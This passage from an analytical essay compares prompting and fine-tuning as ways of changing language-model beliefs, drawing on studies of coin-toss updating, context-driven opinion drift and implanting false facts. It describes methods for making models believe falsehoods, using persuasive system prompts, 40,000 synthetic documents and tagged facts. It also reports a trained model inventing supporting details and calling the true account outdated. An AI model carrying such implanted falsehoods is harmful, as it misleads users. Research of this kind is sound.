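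The opposing argument is that a prompt has the same effect as one of those patches to the weights, and changing the weights changes the prior, so a prompt changes the prior too. The argument has some merit for an ideal conditioner. Someone who conditions on the notice and then on a second piece of evidence ends up with the same probabilities as someone who starts with the posterior from the notice as their prior and conditions only on the second piece. This is true even if the second piece is news that the notice was forged, because the posterior already includes what they should think in that case.

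Prompting and fine-tuning can still differ in whether the evidence can be removed. If a user deletes the notice from the context, the model's probability for York returns to 0.1, whether or not anyone has a reason to doubt the notice. If only the posterior remains, there is no notice to delete, and the probability will fall only in response to further evidence. A fine-tuned model can also be reset from a saved copy of its original weights, but less selectively. A user can delete the third of ten messages and keep the other nine, whereas removing the third of ten training examples usually requires going back to a copy saved before that example and training again on the seven that followed.

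All this applies to ideal conditioners, whose beliefs respond to evidence in the same way however they arose. That may not be true of language models.

### The same prediction with different futures

Suppose two people are each about to predict a coin toss. We can describe their beliefs by Beta distributions, where Beta(a, b) is roughly the belief of someone who has counted a heads and b tails, and predicts heads with probability a/(a + b). A third person has agreed to assume a probability of 0.714, whatever happens. All three then see ten tails:

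| Belief | Probability of heads now | After ten tails |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(10, 4) | 0.714 | 0.417 |
| Beta(50, 20) | 0.714 | 0.625 |
| Assumed to be 0.714 | 0.714 | 0.714 |

Beta(10, 4), Beta(50, 20) and a fixed assumption that the probability is 5/7 all give the same first prediction, so that prediction alone can't tell them apart. The two Beta distributions differ only in degree, because a little more evidence would bring Beta(10, 4) closer to Beta(50, 20), while the assumption differs in kind because no amount of evidence changes it. To compare prompting with fine-tuning, we would therefore have to bring two models to the same answer, one by prompting and the other by fine-tuning, and then give both the same new evidence.

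Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, did this for several kinds of prompt. They gave nine open models, with between 8 and 397 billion parameters, information about a coin as a record of individual tosses, as a summary of the counts, as a probability reported by a source, or as an instruction to assume a probability. Then they added the same new tosses and measured how much weight the model gave to its earlier belief. If the answer afterwards changes by *a* for each unit of change in the old proportion of heads, and by *S* for each unit of change in the new one, then with m new tosses the earlier belief has a weight of

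$$w = m \times \frac{a}{S}$$

Given 16 new tosses, an ideal conditioner that started with a uniform prior and has already seen 64 tosses has slopes a = 64/82 and S = 16/82, so the weight is 64. A model with a = 0.5 and S = 0.4 would weight the same 64 tosses as if there were only 20.

A record and a summary of 64 tosses contain the same evidence about the coin, so each should have a weight of 64. In the nine models, the record was worth between 20 and 53 tosses and the summary between 9 and 151. The wording of the question also mattered a great deal. Li and colleagues asked either how many heads to expect in the next hundred tosses or how probable heads was on the next toss:

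| Model | Record, next hundred | Summary, next hundred | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

No fixed prior over the coin's bias can produce these numbers by conditioning, because anyone with one set of beliefs about the coin would give both questions the same answer. The models also treated the assumed probability inconsistently. When Li and colleagues asked about the next hundred tosses, every model held it fixed despite new tosses, as one would expect of a supposition, but four models revised it when asked about the next toss.

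Li and colleagues suggest that the models keep no count of the evidence behind an answer and recompute its weight from whatever text they attend to. Their explanation is supported by the results from three of the models, which gave 64 tosses a weight between 58 and 67 in both the summary and the record when they wrote out the old and new counts before answering. The failure is therefore not a fixed limit of prompting. Among the commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight near 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the record.

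Li and colleagues changed a model's beliefs without changing the record of tosses it had read, by adding a vector to its activations. In Llama-3.1-8B, this changed the prediction as much as a different record would have. But after 16 new tosses, at most 12% of the change remained, compared with 42% of the difference between real records. In Qwen3.8-27B, which mostly uses a recurrent state in place of attention, 40% of the change remained, compared with 29% for real records. So a belief that doesn't come from text can be easier or harder to overturn than one that does, depending on the model. Li and colleagues did not test fine-tuning, so we don't know which of these a fine-tuned belief would resemble.

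### Opinions that shift without a relevant reason

It is easy to say how far a belief about a coin should move, but harder for political and moral opinions. We can still ask whether a model changes those opinions because of something relevant in its context. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their views, had them debate or read, and then repeated the questions. After ten rounds of debate with another model, GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its answers on moral dilemmas and on whether to comply with risky requests. When the other model tried to persuade it with relevant facts, it changed 72.7%.

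These are large shifts, but Geng and colleagues chose risky requests that one model had accepted and another refused, so the answers were probably less settled than most. A changed answer about whether to comply may also reflect a change in willingness rather than belief. And some answers would change if the same question were asked twice, because models' outputs are partly random.

In another experiment, models read up to 80,000 words by conservative or progressive authors and then answered 51 survey questions on subjects such as gun control. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers and GPT-5 changed 13.5%. The reading also affected tool use. In tasks where each choice of tool implied a political position, the choices shifted by 23.3% for Grok 4 and 10.1% for GPT-5.

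To see whether the arguments in the texts caused the shifts, Geng and colleagues removed the sentences most closely related to each question. On a selection of conservative texts and survey topics, Grok 4 changed 90% of its answers with the full texts and still changed 90% after they blanked out the 200 most relevant sentences. Someone who was persuaded by a book's case for gun rights should be less persuaded by a copy that leaves that case out.

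The control is limited because 200 sentences, at twenty words each, are only about 5% of an 80,000-word text, and the researchers selected them by similarity of meaning, which can miss an argument from general principles. But the result would also fit if the model used a long conservative text to infer what kind of answer the rest of the conversation calls for, much as it can use examples to recognise a task on the Bayesian account of in-context learning. The model would then be conditioning on the text without treating it as a reason to oppose gun control. Geng and colleagues measured the shifts immediately and did not study how long they last.

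### One number behind many answers

If a model's answers depend so much on wording, it may seem doubtful that the model has a belief to change. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether a single hidden number could account for a model's different answers about the same case. They used 500 cases from each of three domains: patients who might have kidney disease, players who might be the werewolf in a hidden-role game, and social-science experiments whose results the model had to forecast.

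For each case they asked 16 questions in separate prompts. Three asked how likely something was, and thirteen asked for a decision. Some of the decisions were equivalent for anyone who maximises expected value. For example, one should test a patient whose probability of disease is above one third if a missed case costs twice as much as a false alarm, and one should accept a bet that wins two points if the patient is ill and loses one point otherwise. Smolin and Wilder assumed that each decision depends on a degree of belief z between 0 and 1 through the equation

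$$\log \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \log \frac{z}{1 - z}, \qquad \beta_j > 0$$

α and β can differ between questions but are the same for every case. This is restrictive because a higher z must always make "yes" more likely. Smolin and Wilder then inferred z from a model's answers to some questions and used it to predict the model's other answers.

For the most capable models, the predictions put two cases in the right order between 80% and 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Weaker models were much less predictable and often gave different answers to equivalent decisions. In the best models, asking only for a probability provided over 90% of the predictive power of all the answers combined.

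This gives some support to treating prompting and fine-tuning alike. A patient's test results are in the context and most of the model's medical knowledge is in its weights, yet a single probability, z, summarises what they jointly lead the model to do. But z would be 0.714 for both Beta(10, 4) and Beta(50, 20), so the success of the test doesn't show how firmly a model holds its belief.

Another part of the study found a change that fits none of the four definitions. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about each case five times, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in a model's answers to a case came from differences between its pieces of reasoning. The model received no new evidence during this process. An ideal conditioner already knows every consequence of its beliefs, as agents in AGM normally do, so it gains nothing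 by reasoning. A language model's reasoning adds tokens to its context, which can change the probability it gives.

### Facts put into the weights

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared prompting and fine-tuning by trying to make Llama 3.3 70B believe 24 false claims. One was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. For prompting, they had another model write 20 persuasive system prompts and chose the best. For fine-tuning, they generated 40,000 documents, such as textbooks and news articles, that treated the claim as true, and mixed them with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They also tried model editing, which directly changes the weights thought to store a fact.

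Prompting and fine-tuning both led the model to use all but the most absurd false claims in tasks only distantly related to them. When asked to write software for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance costs, the model generally assumed the higher temperature. Direct editing was much less effective. Unlike the bare statements behind the reversal curse, the 40,000 documents stated the claim in many ways and explained its consequences, which gave the model much more to learn from during fine-tuning.

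The fine-tuned model usually kept its claim when another model argued against it for four turns, while the prompted model often abandoned it. Telling the model to *pretend* that a claim was true worked well for direct questions but poorly when the researchers also told it to scrutinise its reasoning. The prompted model therefore behaved somewhat like someone supposing a claim, and the fine-tuned model behaved more like someone who believed it.

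But this needn't be a difference in kind. As the coin example shows, an ideal conditioner would also be harder to persuade otherwise after 40,000 independent reports than after one. The documents in each set weren't independent, however, because they all elaborated a single invented story. An ideal conditioner who knew this would count each set as little more than one report. Fine-tuning seems to have given the repetition too much weight.

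Resistance to challenge isn't always good. In one test, Slocum and colleagues truthfully told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from first principles. A reasonable believer would have become less confident, but the fine-tuned model's belief fell only slightly, while the prompted model's fell a lot. Slocum and colleagues count the smaller drop as a sign of deeper belief, but on this test the prompted model responded better to evidence.

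Some of the fine-tuned beliefs were also less like ordinary beliefs than they first appeared. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text. Standard probes read most false claims as true after either method. A stricter probe, tested on a smaller fine-tuned model, could still distinguish all but the most plausible from real knowledge. One of the features that it relied on was active for hypothetical scenarios, so supposition may be possible in the weights as well as in a prompt. (Slocum and colleagues warn that a model can represent two claims differently without disbelieving either.)

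Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, combined prompting and fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about false facts, each preceded by its fact in a special tag. They then used the tag to give the model facts it had not seen in training. The share of answers that relied on the new fact without mentioning its source rose from 0.09 to 0.65 after training on 100 facts, and to 0.86 after 10,000.

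Part of this rise is a change in how the model words its answers. The original model sometimes went along with a tagged fact but nearly always cited the tag as its source, which counted as a failure under this measure. Yet a person who says "according to the notice, the office is in York" may well believe it. The trained model also invented supporting details and called the true account outdated, so the change went beyond no longer citing the tag. It still gave in to contradiction more often than models fine-tuned on a single fact.

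The experiment fits the standard division between prior and evidence unusually well. Training taught the model how much to trust the tag, and the prompt supplied the fact. At the chosen learning rate, false claims without the tag had no more effect than they did before training. At higher rates, the model asserted them even without the tag. Depending on the learning rate, the same procedure could therefore change only the model's standards of evidence or implant the false beliefs as well.

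Hase and colleagues compared changes to a language model's weights with exact Bayesian updates. They trained a small language model from scratch on sentences generated from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and fitted a Bayesian model to the same data. They then edited a fact in the language model and gave the Bayesian model the same information. The language model learned the new sentence, but its probabilities for related facts consistently differed from the Bayesian model's.

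Suppose that a tenth of the vertebrates in a collection are venomous, and half of the invertebrates are. If an animal is equally likely to be either, the probability that it is venomous is 0.3. If new evidence raises the probability that it is a vertebrate to 0.95, the probability that it is venomous should fall to 0.12. A model that now answers "vertebrate" but still assigns a probability of 0.3 to "venomous" has changed one answer without updating another that depends on it.

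Hase and colleagues also question why a few training steps on an input and an output should activate any learned process for revising beliefs. The training pair "The Space Needle is in" and "London" gives no source or reason for the claim. A model that reads the claim in a prompt can judge whether to trust it, but when a model is trained on the pair, the size of the change depends on how badly it predicted "London", not on how credible the claim is.

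### One kind, two kinds or several dimensions

The simplest of the three remaining views is that prompting and fine-tuning are the same kind of belief change. Both alter a model's dispositions, and an ideal Bayesian reasoner could store its updated beliefs and use them as the prior for later evidence. This view is right that a belief's content need not depend on where it is stored. But the ideal case requires both methods to produce the same responses to all later evidence, and language models don't respond consistently even to two prompts with the same information. A weight update that reproduces a prompt's effect on one answer doesn't guarantee that the model will give the same answer to the next question, or revise its answer in the same way.

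On the second view, prompts provide evidence and fine-tuning changes the model's standards for judging evidence. The tagged facts fit this division well. But a user can write "ignore anything from this newspaper", which changes how the model treats later evidence, and fine-tuning can teach a single fact while leaving the model's standards largely unchanged. A defender can correctly reply that the weights still determine what the model does with the user's instruction, but this only identifies the outermost rule for a model in use.

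The remaining view compares methods of belief change on four dimensions instead of sorting them into kinds. *Persistence* is how long a change lasts, and *scope* is how many conversations it affects. *Inferential reach* is how widely the model uses a new belief to reach other conclusions, and *responsiveness to reasons* is whether it adopts and revises the belief for good reasons.

| Method | Persistence and scope | Inferential reach | Responsiveness to reasons |
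|---|---|---|---|
| Document in the context | One conversation, unless software adds it to all | Usually wide | Can judge the source, but often misjudges the weight of evidence |
| Instruction to assume or pretend | The same | Good on direct questions | Varies with the question, and often gives way to scrutiny |
| Fine-tuning on a bare statement | Lasting, in all conversations | Often narrow | Training ignores the source unless the data make it relevant |
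| Fine-tuning on thousands of documents | Lasting, in all conversations | Wide for plausible claims | Resists challenges, including justified ones |
| Distilling a prompt into the weights | Lasting, in all conversations | Close to the prompt's where tested | Little tested |

The dimensions don't always vary together, so they can't be reduced to two kinds of belief change. Three of the methods change the weights permanently but differ greatly in reach, and a hidden prompt can be as lasting and widely shared as fine-tuning. This third view therefore fits the evidence best, although it doesn't give a single answer.

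The best remaining argument that prompting and fine-tuning are different kinds of belief change is about whether the model responds to reasons. A model can read a forged notice in its prompt and reject it, while training on the notice pushes the weights towards repeating it. This difference is important, but it comes from the training target rather than from the use of weights. Suppose the model reads the notice, judges it to be forged and answers "Leeds". Training the model on that answer without the notice then stores the result of its own judgement in the weights.

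Li and colleagues propose an experiment to separate the two explanations. Researchers would fine-tune two copies of a model, one on examples of coin tosses and the other directly on the probability of heads, until both predict the same probability. They would then show both copies the same contrary evidence. If the copies revised their predictions by different amounts, they would differ in the same way that prompting and fine-tuning are supposed to, even though both had been trained by changing their weights. Nobody has yet reported the result.
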